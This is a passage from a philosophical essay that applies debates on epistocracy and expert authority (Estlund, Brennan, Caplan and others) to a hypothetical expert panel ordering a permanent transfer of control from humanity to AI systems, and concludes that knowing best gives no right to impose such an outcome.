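Jeffrey's proposal avoids some problems with voter exams. Doctors and climate scientists already have standards for who counts as an expert, and the public mostly trusts their credentials. An institution can also combine the knowledge of many specialists and act quickly in a crisis. It is less clear that any existing institution has authority purely because of its expertise. She suggests the World Trade Organization, which ruled on a European ban on seal products. But its members joined by treaty and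 agreed to its dispute procedures. She accepts that whether any real institution qualifies is largely an empirical question.

Jeffrey sets two limits on these institutions that matter for succession. First, they have authority only within their field, and she does not count them as moral experts. Climate scientists can tell people how air travel affects the climate, but they have no standing to tell them that climate change should take priority over poverty. Second, their directives must leave people real choices. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Liberia, many people refused to follow health rules that conflicted with their religious and burial customs. Jeffrey concludes that experts should offer several ways to comply, so that everyone can choose at least one without giving up a reasonable fundamental commitment. If experts limited each person's carbon emissions, for example, people could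 choose how to reduce or offset theirs.

The panel's order breaks both limits. Whether AI should replace humanity is largely a question about what is valuable, however much technical knowledge it also involves. And if control passes to AI systems permanently, people whose fundamental commitment is to human self-government will have no alternative.

### The argument applied to succession

Even so, a defender of the panel can use this material to make a serious argument, starting with the stakes. A foolish tariff puts some people out of work, but succession would determine the future of everyone alive and of generations not yet born, who cannot vote on it. If a defendant has a right to a competent jury, people surely have a right to competent judges of this question.

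*Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons, 2022) explains another usual epistocratic worry, that ignorant voters can vote against their own interests and that politicians can do harm by catering to them. To judge succession well, a voter would need to know how reliably AI systems pursue the aims people give them, and what human life would probably be like once they were in charge. Many voters don't know the unemployment rate, and with one vote among 200 million, they have little reason to spend months studying AI.

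The defender can then point out that a mistake may be permanent. Democracy is attractive partly because voters can throw out a bad government and learn from the experience. After a permanent transfer of control there would be no next election, so the decision has to be right the first time, and the panel is more likely to get it right. Refusing the transfer would also affect everyone. Mill's point about joint concerns applies here, because if the public overrules the panel, the better judges have to live with the worse judges' choice. If AI government would have prevented some catastrophe, voters who rejected it out of ignorance would have imposed that catastrophe on everyone else.

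A right to make one's own mistakes does not settle the matter, because this mistake would fall on other people too. But the argument treats permanence poorly. Suppose succession had an even chance of being best before anyone judged it, and the panel then favours it while the public opposes it. On the figures given earlier, if the two groups' errors are independent, the panel is right in six out of seven such cases. If L is the loss from a mistaken succession and D is the loss from wrongly holding back, the expected loss is L/7 from following the panel and 6D/7 from following the public. The panel is therefore the better guide only if L is less than six times D.

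If holding back only means reconsidering the question in ten years, the loss from holding back, D, could be fairly small, and human extinction could easily be more than six times as bad. If delay would be disastrous, D is much larger and the panel's advice looks better. So because succession may be irreversible, even someone who trusts the experts more than the public normally has reason to be cautious. That irreversibility supports a power to block succession, like the epistocratic veto, more readily than a power to order it.

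### The competence principle and the panel

A public vote in favour of succession could violate the competence principle. If most voters knew almost nothing about AI and chose succession because they liked the sound of it, they would wrong the minority even if succession turned out well. The panel's defenders might welcome this conclusion, but it would not give the panel the right to decide. The principle only disqualifies people from deciding, and Brennan says that it does not make experts anyone's boss.

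The panel also has to pass the same test. Its members are right 90% of the time on forecasting questions, but nobody has a record of judging successions. Good forecasts would not excuse a bad decision about succession, just as Brennan's jurors could not defend one bad verdict by pointing to their good ones. The principle strictly forbids only incompetent decisions, and an untested panel might be competent. But Brennan's reason for the principle was that nobody should force undue risks on others, which applies to untested judgement as well as bad judgement. It would be wrong to make people take a drug that no one had tried, even if it later proved excellent. The panel would need to show that it was competent on this question before it enforced its answer.

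Kogelmann explains why that would be difficult. He argues that political competence includes not only good reasoning and factual knowledge but also moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it. Without these moral qualities, a well-informed electorate could knowingly vote for racial segregation. An exam can test what people know, but everyone will say yes when asked whether they try to act justly. Outward signs of good character don't solve the problem either. If volunteers got the vote because they tend to be decent people, people who only wanted power would start volunteering, and volunteering would soon stop indicating decency. The panel example assumes that its members act in good faith. Anyone setting up a real panel would have to check whether they do, and a forecasting record would not help much.

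A defender could reply that nobody can pass such a strict test, so the principle would also prevent anyone from banning succession. With a ban, the state would impose a high-stakes decision on people who wanted to build successors, and they too could demand that competent people make it. But a later government could lift a ban, so a mistaken ban would usually expose people to less risk than a mistaken decision in favor of succession.

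The defender might also say that the panel, though imperfect, is less incompetent than the public. Brennan defends voter exams this way, as the lesser of two injustices. But he admits that he does not know whether exams would produce better government, and he suggests trying them first in one fairly uncorrupt state, such as New Hampshire, and expanding the scheme if it works. Permanent succession could not be tested this way. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that the biggest problem with epistocracy may be that we lack the knowledge to make it work well. That worry is greater for succession because there is only one attempt.

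### Unequal power within a constitution

Brennan wants power spread widely, not held by a small group of experts. In a blog post, *Return of the Philosopher King?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians), he agrees with Plato that philosopher-kings would govern better than a democracy, but also with Aristotle that none exist. He thinks governing is too hard for one person, and that an office with that much power would attract people who would abuse it. His epistocracies therefore keep a bill of rights, judicial review and checks and balances. The party in office could still rig the exam in its own favour. *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* (2025) argues that critics have overstated this danger, and that if it is serious, it counts against many other institutions too.

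Brennan also distinguishes epistocracy from technocracy, in which small panels of expert officials carry out large-scale social engineering. Two hundred researchers who order the permanent transfer of control to AI fit his description of technocracy far better than that of epistocracy. Under a voter exam, they would vote alongside everyone else who passed. Under the simulated oracle, their views would count as those of 200 citizens in a very large population. Even on a council with a veto, they could strike down a law bringing about succession but could not pass one.

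Some of these arrangements resemble institutions that democracies already have. Brennan calls the US Supreme Court "a kind of epistocratic council", according to Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian Technocrats*, a critical review of his book. Voters and legislators can change the powers of such bodies by amending the constitution. An electorate chosen by exam could likewise vote to abolish the exam, but no human electorate could reverse a permanent succession by AI.

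## Why knowing best does not by itself give a right to command

Even if a panel of AI experts could prove to everyone that it knew best whether AI should succeed humanity, it would not follow that anyone had to obey it. A person can accept that the panel knows best and deny that she owes it obedience without contradicting herself. Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy" is the mistake of inferring that someone should rule from the fact that they know best what should be done.

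### The missing premise

Estlund made the point in a 2003 paper, *Why Not Epistocracy?*, before he had settled on the name. The paper discusses Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund was willing to grant that some people are experts on moral as well as technical questions, and he left open whether the educated are wiser than everyone else. He denied only that any such wisdom could justify giving them more power, since other citizens could reasonably doubt it. His objection differed from the usual ones, which denied that education makes people better at ruling or appealed to a right to equal treatment.

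Estlund also considered a reply that goes back to Aristotle. The best performer on a test would do better with help from the next few, even though each helper lowers the group's average ability. Similarly, the 200 researchers might judge succession better if they deliberated with people who know less than they do. But Estlund saw that this doesn't give those people a vote, because the wise could listen to everybody and then vote among themselves. So the value of consulting widely is not enough to defeat the panel's claim.

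In a 2006 debate with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund compared the epistocrat's fallacious reasoning to saying, "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." The second sentence doesn't follow from the first without another premise. Estlund suggested the premise that whoever actually knows best what should be done may make laws accordingly and enforce them. This makes the argument valid, but he found the premise implausible. If it were true, we could find out whether Catholics had a right to rule everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism was correct. And if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether it was. The argument is no better when it is made for economists or AI researchers.

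In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund asks you to suppose that your religious outlook is not the true one. If those who know should rule, then people with the true outlook should rule you, even though you sincerely believe they are mistaken. The same difficulty arises if a rival panel, equally eminent, expects succession to be a catastrophe and orders every AI company to close. The engineer at the power grid then has two sets of orders. If authority belongs to whoever is right about succession, she cannot tell which panel to obey until she has answered the question herself, and by then she no longer needs an order.

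The panel's defender can reply that the panel's forecasting record identifies it as the better judge, so she doesn't need to answer the question first. This improves the argument but changes its premise, because authority would then depend on both what the panel knows and a credential that other people can check and accept.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* questions whether "fallacy" is the right word, because an epistocrat who says openly that superior knowledge confers authority makes no logical error and at worst starts from a false premise. This seems right, though the epistocrat still has to defend that premise. The charge of fallacy applies to people who leave it unstated.

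The same paper gives another reason to think the premise is false: who decides can affect what the options are. Suppose the panel, acting alone, could carry out a transfer to AI only by force, and the best result it could get this way is worth 50 on some scale. A public that decided for itself might have options worth 80 and 70, because people cooperate more readily with their own decisions. Even if the public mistakenly chose the option worth 70, it would do better than the panel would by choosing perfectly from its own options.

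Experts could still have authority on this view. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses*, Estlund says he thinks his question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer, but that "because I know best" isn't one. Later in the debate, he said that the economists' superior wisdom would justify their rule, within limits, if that wisdom were acceptable to all reasonable points of view.

### Caplan's replies

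Caplan had started the debate, collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, with evidence that voters make systematic mistakes. In one survey, 47% of non-economists thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the US economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists thought it was no reason at all. Caplan suggested letting the government's Council of Economic Advisers strike down laws as "uneconomical", and giving college graduates an extra vote. Estlund replied that economists might well perform better than democracy, and that his "morally wise mother" might perform better than the economists, but that neither fact would give anyone a right to rule.

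Caplan asked whether Estlund therefore supported democracy however bad its decisions were. In Cato Unbound's *Knowing and Ruling* (2006), Estlund answered that the quality of decisions matters, but that knowing best still gives nobody a right to rule. A jury trial shows how both can be true. A verdict binds people partly because trials are fairly good at telling the guilty from the innocent, and a court that flipped coins would not deserve the same respect. But a neighbour who knows that an acquitted man is guilty has no authority to punish him by locking him in her cellar, even though she knows better than the jury did.

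Caplan's next reply, in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), was that majorities boss people around too. If a panel of economists blocks a tariff the majority wants, he wrote, it is mainly preventing the majority from bossing consumers around. He added that if it is arrogant to boss people around because you know better, it must be more arrogant to do it when you don't.

Estlund agreed that a ruling majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. He developed the point much later in a draft paper, *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019). He argues there that people in a democracy are still subject to one another, but symmetrically, so that nobody has legal power over another person that the other lacks over them. Extra votes for some people would break this symmetry. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick quote, Estlund says that epistocracy also involves "something additional",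 an invidious comparison that ranks some people as fitter to rule than others in order to justify giving them more power. A voter who loses a referendum had as much say as anyone on the winning side, whereas the engineer has no say in the panel's order, and the panel excludes her because it considers her judgement worse than its own.

However, Estlund thinks symmetry can be overridden. Adults deny children the vote, apparently because children are so much less competent, and he allows that a large enough gap between adults might in principle justify unequal power too. But he doubts that the gap alone could be enough. A reasonably competent adult can run her own life even if someone else would run it better, so there is probably a level of competence above which people keep their rights, however clever the alternative ruler is. The public in the panel example is right 60% of the time, which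 is better than chance, but no one knows where the threshold lies for a decision as large as succession.

In a further post on Cato Unbound (2006), Caplan wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". Estlund agreed that numbers by themselves do little to justify power. In his view, democratic decisions get their authority from a procedure in which many people think together and do better than chance, without anyone having to sort them into the wise and the ignorant.

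Estlund also thinks the majority's authority has limits. Caplan had asked whether people who refuse to second-guess the majority would push others off the Brooklyn Bridge if the majority ordered everyone to jump and some refused. Estlund's position doesn't commit him to that. He said that a majority may not, for example, boil people in oil, and that he had argued only that a majority's being mistaken is not always enough to justify overruling it. So a referendum in favour of succession might also lack authority.

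The tariff example is Caplan's best, and it supports one kind of expert panel. If the public voted for succession and the panel blocked it, the panel would be protecting the people who had voted against. But the panel in the example is ordering succession, so it is more like a council of economists that imposes a tariff on everyone because it has worked out that a tariff would be best.

### Advice and demands

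*Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which you have good reasons to save for retirement and a financial expert tells you how best to do it. You would do well to follow her directions, and perhaps even to treat them as if they were orders, but she has no authority over you. If you spend the money on a boat, you may be foolish, but you have not disobeyed her, and she has no standing to call you to account.

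Darwall thinks authority requires this standing, and that it can come only from a relationship in which people are accountable to one another. A government can establish such a relationship with its citizens through a democratic election, but not by being right about pensions.

Darwall was arguing against Joseph Raz, who sees legitimate authority as a service. On this view, an authority earns its position by helping people act on the reasons they already have. The financial expert seems to do that, and so would the panel if succession were best. But Raz conceded in his reply to Darwall that expertise is not sufficient for practical authority. He wrote that it matters only in combination with other considerations, such as a need for people to coordinate.

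Peter agrees that expertise isn't sufficient for authority, but she thinks Darwall goes too far in ruling it out as a ground. She argues that just as people hold themselves accountable for believing what the evidence supports, they can be accountable to truths about what they have reason to do, and expertise about those truths can then be one ground of authority. She adds that political questions are often so complex that people can validly contest anyone's claim to expertise, so she thinks accountability between citizens still matters. On her view, the panel's knowledge could count towards its authority, but only if it were much less open to dispute than political expertise usually is.

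The retirement example is easier than succession in one respect, because you are the main person who suffers if you ignore the financial expert. If the engineer ignores the panel and succession really would be best, billions of people could be worse off. Perhaps she would then have wronged them, and they could hold her to account, but the right to complain would belong to them, not to the panel. Similarly, a bystander who knows that I owe you money can't collect the debt. The panel would need some connection to the people who stand to lose, such as an appointment from them, before it could demand anything on their behalf.

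### Disqualifying the incompetent

Brennan accepts that expertise does not by itself give anyone authority over others. Caplan's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, on Econlib, quotes him as saying that a nutritionist may not force people to follow a diet, even if she knows it would be good for them. He adds that you may not make someone listen to the newest Celine Dion album, even if you can prove they would love it. Brennan therefore replaces Estlund's authority tenet with an "anti-authority tenet", under which citizens' ignorance, incompetence or moral unreasonableness about politics is a good enough reason to deny them authority over other people.

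The new tenet draws on his competence principle and applies Estlund's question to ignorant voters, who also have to explain what makes them boss when they help to impose a bad law on their neighbours. On this version of epistocracy, some people lose power or never get it because of their ignorance, but nobody gains power because of their knowledge.

But as a blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics points out, the competence principle identifies only people who should not have authority, so it gives the panel little support. Suppose the public really is too ignorant to decide about succession and the anti-authority tenet rules it out. The 200 researchers still have no more authority than they had before. When a judge dismisses all 12 jurors for ignoring the evidence, a spectator who followed every word of the trial does not become the jury. The court has to choose new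 jurors by a procedure that gives them the right to decide.

This gap is smaller in Brennan's own proposals. People who pass a voter exam were already citizens with a vote, so whatever gave them a share in governing before the exam still does afterwards. The panel's members had no share in governing beyond their 200 votes among millions.

If nobody is fit to order succession, nobody has to order it, at least as long as waiting is not itself a disaster. The panel's defender could say that somebody has to decide, and that competent people are the only candidates left. This is a fair point about ordinary government, since a country can't do without courts or taxes, but it is much weaker for succession. Brennan defends restricted suffrage in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* as the lesser of two injustices, but choosing an electorate, unlike ordering succession, is something a country has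 to do.

Another problem is who judges competence. When Caplan first wrote about Brennan's argument on Econlib (2011), a reader objected that determining competence is itself a power, so the anti-authority tenet recreates the authority tenet at the step of judging competence. This objection would be correct if the panel declared the public incompetent and then decided in its place, because the panel would be relying on its own superior knowledge both to judge the public and to decide for it. Brennan can partly answer the objection by letting the public choose the exam, but the panel has not consulted the public.

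Excluding people also may not achieve what Brennan wants. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* argues that restricting who can vote cannot guarantee that voters decide competently. It proposes putting more of the burden on political parties, because voters can easily choose competently when every party is sound. Similarly, the panel could use its knowledge to warn people about the worst forms of succession and leave the choice to them.

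### "I command no one, I only build"

A developer of AI systems might agree with all this but say it doesn't apply to him. He gives nobody orders and threatens nobody with prison. He builds AI systems, customers choose to use them, and if those systems eventually run the world, he would say, it will be because they were better at it. Estlund defines authority as the power to create duties by commanding, so the developer is right that he claims none. He doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy either. He claims only a liberty to build, which is closer to what AI companies do than the panel's order is.

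But people have to justify interfering with others as well as commanding them. Estlund points out that if I refuse to let you use my car, you may not use it, even if I am wrong to refuse. He distinguishes this kind of interference with property from authority, which merely puts people under obligations. Succession resembles taking the car, because people who lose control of their future lose something important whether or not anyone ordered them to hand it over. Showing that they were wrong to want to keep it would not be enough to justify taking it.

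Caplan's position gives the developer little support, though Caplan is a libertarian and well disposed to people who build things. In the 2006 debate, Caplan said he would let an individual ruin his own life even if Caplan knew for certain what was best for that person. He denied the majority the same latitude because, when it votes for price controls on gasoline, everyone has to live with the shortages. By that standard the developer has a weaker case than the majority, since everyone would have to live with his mistake too, and he hasn't held a vote. Estlund made a similar point about markets. He wrote that if consumers underestimate the dangers of global warming, they might destroy the planet, although none of them is giving anyone orders.

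The developer's best answer is that inventors have always changed other people's lives without asking them. No one elected the inventors of the printing press or the internet, and hardly anyone thinks they needed authority. If inventions that affect everyone required everyone's agreement, there would be very few inventions.

That answer works for most technology because people can respond to it afterwards. Governments licensed and censored printing, rival printers copied it, and some people ignored it. The inventors left everyone else's ability to respond largely intact. Succession would remove that ability. If it went badly, humans could not regulate it, because they would no longer determine what happens.

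Estlund (2019) distinguishes power over an outcome from power over people. Voters who choose a street's name have power over the outcome but no obvious power over each other, whereas voters who set a speed limit do have power over each other, because the police will enforce it. Estlund counts a person as subject to others as soon as they are able to make laws that apply to her, even if they have made none yet. If the developer's AI systems end up in a position to make the rules, everyone is subject to them from that moment. The developer might insist that he has only affected an outcome and has no power over anyone, since he has made no rules himself, but a general who installs a dictator and then retires could say the same. If succession meant human extinction, the main objection would be to the deaths rather than to the subjection.

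His customers' choices don't give him the right to decide either. They can't consent on behalf of people who never used his product, and using a chatbot to write emails doesn't mean accepting it as a ruler.

How much developers have to justify depends on what they are doing. Someone who improves a coding assistant isn't imposing succession on anyone. Thousands of such small steps might still add up to an outcome that nobody had the right to impose, and it is hard to say who would then owe the rest of humanity an explanation. But a company that intends its systems to take permanent control, or can see that they will, is knowingly settling the future for people who have not agreed, and it needs a justification that takes account of them.

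If the developer says that those people will be better off, he may be right, but he is again claiming to know best. Estlund holds that preventing someone's mistakes is often not enough to justify interfering with her choices. The developer would need a further reason to make people who disagree with him live with an outcome they can never reverse.

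## The requirement that power be acceptable to all qualified points of view

If knowing best gives nobody a right to rule, some principle should explain why. Estlund's principle, which he calls the qualified acceptability requirement, concerns what people owe one another when they use power. Roughly, nobody has authority or legitimate coercive power over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept. A point of view is qualified, so that its objections count in political justification, if it isn't crazy, vicious or disqualified in some other way.

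### What must be acceptable, and to whom

The requirement applies to the justification for enforcing a law, not to the law itself. Someone who thinks a new tax is foolish may have a qualified objection to it. The tax can still be legitimate if some argument for enforcing it is beyond qualified objection, for example that it came from a voting procedure no qualified person could reject. But an argument cannot be used if a qualified outlook rejects any doctrine it relies on. Estlund uses "doctrine" for factual claims, moral judgements and practical proposals alike.

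A qualified person's possible objection is enough to defeat a justification, even if nobody raises it. The requirement is only a necessary condition, so a justification that meets it might still fail for another reason. Although the rough version mentions authority, Estlund applies the full requirement only to legitimacy and applies a weaker counterpart to authority. In the panel's case, the requirement therefore applies mainly to the threat to imprison people who obstruct the transfer.

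Estlund adapts the idea that a single objection can be decisive from the American philosopher John Rawls. Liberals have long held that the state may not force a religious creed on people just because the creed is true. Rawls extended this principle of toleration to any moral or philosophical doctrine that a reasonable person could conscientiously reject. If such a doctrine is the only ground for coercing someone, it doesn't help her that most of her neighbours accept it, because she still faces prison for reasons she can't accept given her own outlook.

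The requirement concerns what a person could accept while keeping a qualified outlook, whether or not anyone has asked her, so it differs from a requirement of actual consent. Majority support is neither necessary nor sufficient, since only qualified objections count and a poll doesn't show which ones are qualified. If 99% of people favoured succession and the other 1% had a qualified objection to every argument for imposing it, imposing it would be illegitimate. If 99% opposed a law only because they thought another race had no rights, their objections would not count against it.

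Caplan suspected that the test was democratic all the same. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, he asked whether popularity was secretly the standard of reasonableness, which would make the defence of democracy circular. Estlund replied in Cato Unbound's *General Acceptability Doesn’t Presuppose Democracy* (2006) that the number of people who accept a view has nothing to do with whether it is reasonable. By democracy he means that people actually authorise the laws they live under together. The test involves no such process, and in principle experts could pass it.

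That answers the charge of circularity, but Caplan also described the average American's economic views as "at least moderately crazy and vicious". By his reckoning, the public fails the test. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen makes a similar point in *Estlund on Epistocracy* by imagining a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Nazi objections don't count, so the requirement would not stop the few citizens who aren't Nazis from ruling. He means this as a criticism, because it makes Estlund an epistocrat in extreme cases. The example also confirms that the requirement isn't democracy under another name. But the panel could not use the example against an ordinary public, because Estlund treats many mistaken outlooks as qualified, and one qualified objection is enough to defeat a justification.

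Rawls wrote of "reasonable" citizens, but Estlund prefers "qualified" because the everyday sense of "reasonable" is too broad. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund points out that not long ago, people who were reasonable in that sense disagreed about racial and sexual equality. If their objections had counted, no law based on equality could have been legitimate. "Qualified" is a technical term for outlooks whose objections can defeat a justification, and studying the people we normally call reasonable won't tell us which outlooks those are. Estlund offers no general rule for identifying them and argues case by case.

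### Extra votes for the educated

Estlund thinks every form of epistocracy depends on an invidious comparison, and that no such comparison is acceptable to all qualified points of view. This is easiest to see with particular sages, since it isn't crazy or vicious to doubt that the pope or the Dalai Lama knows best how to govern, even if one of them does. Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is harder to reject, because education does seem to help. Estlund grants that no qualified person could deny that a population with a certain education, perhaps in history, economics and how government works, would tend to rule more wisely than one without it.

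Estlund argues that it doesn't follow from this that the educated part of a population would rule more wisely than the whole. His reason, which he calls the demographic objection, is that educated people may share other features that harm their judgement as much as education improves it. Suppose that schooling raises a voter's chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 70%, but that the people who get schooling share a prejudice that lowers that chance by 15 percentage points on some questions. They would be right only 55% of the time on those questions, and giving them extra votes would make the decisions worse.

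Southern states, for example, used literacy tests to keep black citizens from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Many people object to the tests as unfair. Estlund adds that excluding poor black voters deprived the states of an important perspective on one of the worst injustices of the time. Although a more literate population would govern better, it doesn't follow that government would improve if only literate people could vote.

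Mill's defenders could try to correct the sample by picking a group of graduates that matches the population by race, class and sex, and then by religion and sexual orientation. Estlund replies that the group might still contain more racists than the population at large, which no survey could realistically check. It might also have some distorting feature that nobody has thought of, an objection he calls "conjectural". He doesn't ask everyone to share this worry, but he asks on what grounds we could dismiss a person who has it as unreasonable, given how often education has gone along with privilege.

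Lippert-Rasmussen argues, for several reasons, that this doesn't exclude plural voting. One is that the hidden features might be helpful. If surveys established that graduates were less prejudiced than other people, for example, an informed person would have no good reason to object. His main argument is that an objection isn't qualified if it applies just as well to every alternative. A society must have either equal or unequal votes, and nobody can rule out an unknown bias among either graduates or the majority, so if the mere possibility of bias defeats plural voting, it also defeats equal voting.

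He also points out that a country that denies children the vote may spend too much on the diseases of old age and too little on schools, and that adults have been wrong before about whose interests they could judge. Somebody could object to a voting age under the conjectural standard, yet most people, apparently including Estlund, accept one.

The dissertation *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* tries another way to avoid the requirement, arguing that qualified points of view could reject giving experts more power but not giving the ignorant less. This seems doubtful, because taking votes away from people who fail a test increases the relative power of those who pass, and the literacy tests did their damage by taking votes away.

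### Why majority rule is supposed to escape

Majorities coerce people too, so Estlund has to show that majority rule is not open to the same objections as rule by experts. Jay (2009) argues in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy* that it is open to them. If people are bad at recognising experts, they will presumably also be bad at electing competent politicians, and a majority can be as biased as a small group.

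Estlund accepts that majority rule needs a justification that passes the test. But he thinks unequal votes need a further justification, because they also break the symmetry between citizens. If no one can provide it, then by default no citizen should have that extra power over others, which leaves equal votes.

In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), Estlund defends this distinction against Yuval Eylon, who argued that a lasting majority can be just as troubling as a privileged minority. Estlund says citizens can ask "why them and not me?" when votes are unequal, but equal voting singles nobody out, and a majority is just the people who happened to vote the same way. Groups that keep losing have a serious moral complaint if the laws treat them unjustly, but not merely because they keep losing. He allows that extra votes might avoid an invidious comparison if different groups held them in turn.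 That could help with Lippert-Rasmussen's point about children, since everyone who reaches adulthood gets the vote.

Equal votes alone don't justify coercion, because a coin flip also treats everyone equally. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) holds that democracy must also do better than chance and better than any other procedure that passes the test, and that all qualified points of view must be able to agree that it has some tendency to decide well. A conjectural objection could defeat this argument, namely that majorities may tend to form around shared prejudices that cancel out whatever they gain from discussion.

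Estlund gives two answers to Lippert-Rasmussen's objection. The first is that oppressed minorities have often improved their position through majority voting, because people outside the minority took their side. The second is that he is assessing majority rule under favourable conditions, in which voters aim at the common good. But he isn't sure whether people could reasonably doubt that democracy does better than random choice over time, so the objection has some force. His argument that unequal votes carry an extra burden is strong, but he hasn't fully shown that equal votes can meet their own.

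### The panel's credentials and its conclusion

The panel's order is justified only if these 200 researchers are the right judges of succession and succession would be good. A qualified person might reject either claim.

The panel members' forecasting record is a matter of fact, and someone who checked the scores and still denied them would have a weak objection. But a sane and decent person can doubt that skill at forecasting carries over to judging whether AI should succeed humanity. The demographic objection is also especially strong here. The organisers could balance the panel by sex, race, class, nationality and religion, but every member would still have gained their knowledge of AI by choosing to work on it. People who make that choice may be unusually hopeful about machines, proud of having built them, or alike in some way that no one has noticed.

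Some critics complain that conjectural objections give decisive weight to "mere speculation". Estlund answers that such worries are neither idle nor plainly correct, and that no critic has given a reason to dismiss them. In the panel's case the worry isn't very speculative, because the researchers' careers, friends and fortunes may depend on AI. We usually ask judges with much smaller stakes to step aside.

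Even if everyone accepted the researchers' expertise, their conclusion might still be open to qualified objection. In discussing Mill, Estlund notes that people don't have to surrender their moral judgement even to a procedure they agree is better than the alternatives. Even a good procedure produces some wrong decisions, and any particular decision may be one of them. The engineer at the power grid can consistently believe that the panel is right nine times out of ten and that it is wrong about succession.

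She may also reject the values behind the order. Anyone who judges that succession is best has to weigh human self-government against comfort, and the continued existence of humanity against whatever AI systems would achieve. Religious people may think humans have a duty to care for the world and can't pass that duty on, while secular people may think running our own affairs is much of what makes life worth living. These outlooks contradict each other in places, so some must be mistaken, but they are hardly crazy or vicious.

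The panel might answer that only true objections should count. Estlund discusses this answer using an argument about schools. Suppose Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance, and the state ought to enforce the teaching of such truths in public schools. Then the state ought to enforce the teaching of Christianity. The argument is valid, and an atheist's disbelief doesn't make its first premise false. But if the qualified acceptability requirement is correct, the second premise is false, because important truths don't always justify enforcement. Similarly, even if succession really is best, the premise that the panel may enforce whatever is best could be false. Estlund doesn't claim to have proved that such premises are false. He argues that caring about the truth includes caring about what really justifies coercion, so it gives no advantage to the side that wants to enforce true doctrines.

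A more ambitious reply would be that opponents of succession are disqualified. If they are "speciesists", as Page reportedly said of Musk, their objections might deserve no more weight than a racist's. But qualified people disagree about whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Someone can also refuse to hand over power without thinking the other party inferior, just as the citizens of a small country can consider their neighbours their equals and still object to annexation.

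### Why acceptability should matter

Much of the argument so far depends on this requirement, which has had little support. Estlund reports that the philosopher David Enoch criticizes him for mostly defending it against objections and hardly arguing for it. Estlund admits this. In its favor, he offers the extension of toleration and the question of how some people can be permitted to coerce others who hold conscientious views and could not accept any justification for the coercion. He replies to Enoch that every argument must start from premises it doesn't prove, and that answering objections is one normal way to support a premise.

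Estlund later called this method the "provisional leap". A theorist may adopt an attractive assumption that faces no strong objection, see what theory it produces, and come back to test the assumption if the theory looks promising. He compares this with Darwin, whose theory needed a mechanism of inheritance, although Darwin had no good evidence for any particular one. The method is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but it also means that the panel could reject the requirement without ignoring any proof of it.

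Jay argues that it would be circular to accept the requirement because expertise doesn't bring authority, since the requirement is supposed to explain why it doesn't. He finds the appeal to toleration circular too, since it assumes that overriding reasonable disagreement is objectionable. Someone always has to decide, and he thinks that overriding people's opinions is much less serious than persecuting people for their opinions. He also gives an example in which knowledge apparently does confer authority. After a traffic accident, the one bystander who knows first aid can usually tell the others what to do.

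The first-aid example is a weaker objection to the requirement than it looks. The requirement allows expertise to justify power when nobody can reasonably dispute the expertise or the aim. Everybody at the roadside wants the victim to live, and no qualified person would deny that someone trained in first aid knows better how to save the victim, so the example fits. The helper also exercises less power than someone who puts people in prison.

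Jay's worry about circularity is more serious, but particular cases can support a principle without assuming it. Many people who know nothing of Estlund's theory think it would be wrong to make atheists live by Catholic doctrine, even if the pope were right about God. According to Estlund, Enoch himself suggests that there is something wrong with this, though he would explain it by its bad consequences. Someone who rejects the requirement needs another explanation of such cases, and that explanation might also protect the engineer. If imposing Catholic doctrine on people who reject it has bad consequences, imposing the doctrine that succession is valuable on people who reject it may well have them too.

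Enoch also calls Estlund's decisions about who is qualified "terribly ad hoc", since no general theory supports them. Estlund replies that people can reason well about particular cases without such a theory, just as Enoch can say that one outcome is better than another without a complete account of what makes outcomes good. That reply is fair when the cases are clear, as with Nazis, but it's less reassuring when somebody has to decide whether a person who distrusts AI researchers for no specific reason is cautious or paranoid.

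Another critic, David Copp, accepts that something like the requirement is intuitive but thinks the intuition supports only a weaker version. Estlund requires that no qualified point of view could reject the justification, while Copp's version requires only that every qualified point of view could accept it. The difference matters for someone who values human self-government, but not above everything else. She might be able to either accept or reject the panel's reasoning without giving up anything central to her outlook. Her point of view would make the panel fail Estlund's version but not Copp's. The panel would still fail both if some other qualified point of view, such as one that treats self-government as non-negotiable, could not accept its reasoning.

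### Whether the requirement passes its own test

The requirement is itself a doctrine used in political justification, so it has to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Applying it to itself isn't paradoxical. A rule that all rules must be publicly posted also applies to itself, and it meets its own standard if someone posts it. But if the requirement were unacceptable to even one qualified point of view, nobody could use it to justify anything, even if it were true.

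The members of the qualified group must each recognise all and only that group's members as having a right to reject justifications, a condition Estlund calls insularity. A version of the requirement that gave this right to redheads would fail, because many redheads would find it absurd. But a closed religious sect might pass, if each member thought that only members' objections counted. Since more than one group can approve of itself in this way, Estlund concludes that self-approval can't settle who is qualified, and that the right account of the qualified group must also be true.

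Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, argues that insularity is very hard to achieve. Suppose outlooks lie on a line from 0 to 10, and each counts every outlook within three points of itself as qualified. If the qualified outlooks are those from 4 to 6, they all recognise each other. But a person at 4 also recognises outlooks down to 1, and a person at 6 recognises outlooks up to 9, so they disagree about who else counts. To agree, the person at 4 would have to accept everyone up to 6 while rejecting the outlook at 3.9, which is much closer to her own. Making the group larger or smaller doesn't remove this strange lopsidedness at its edges.

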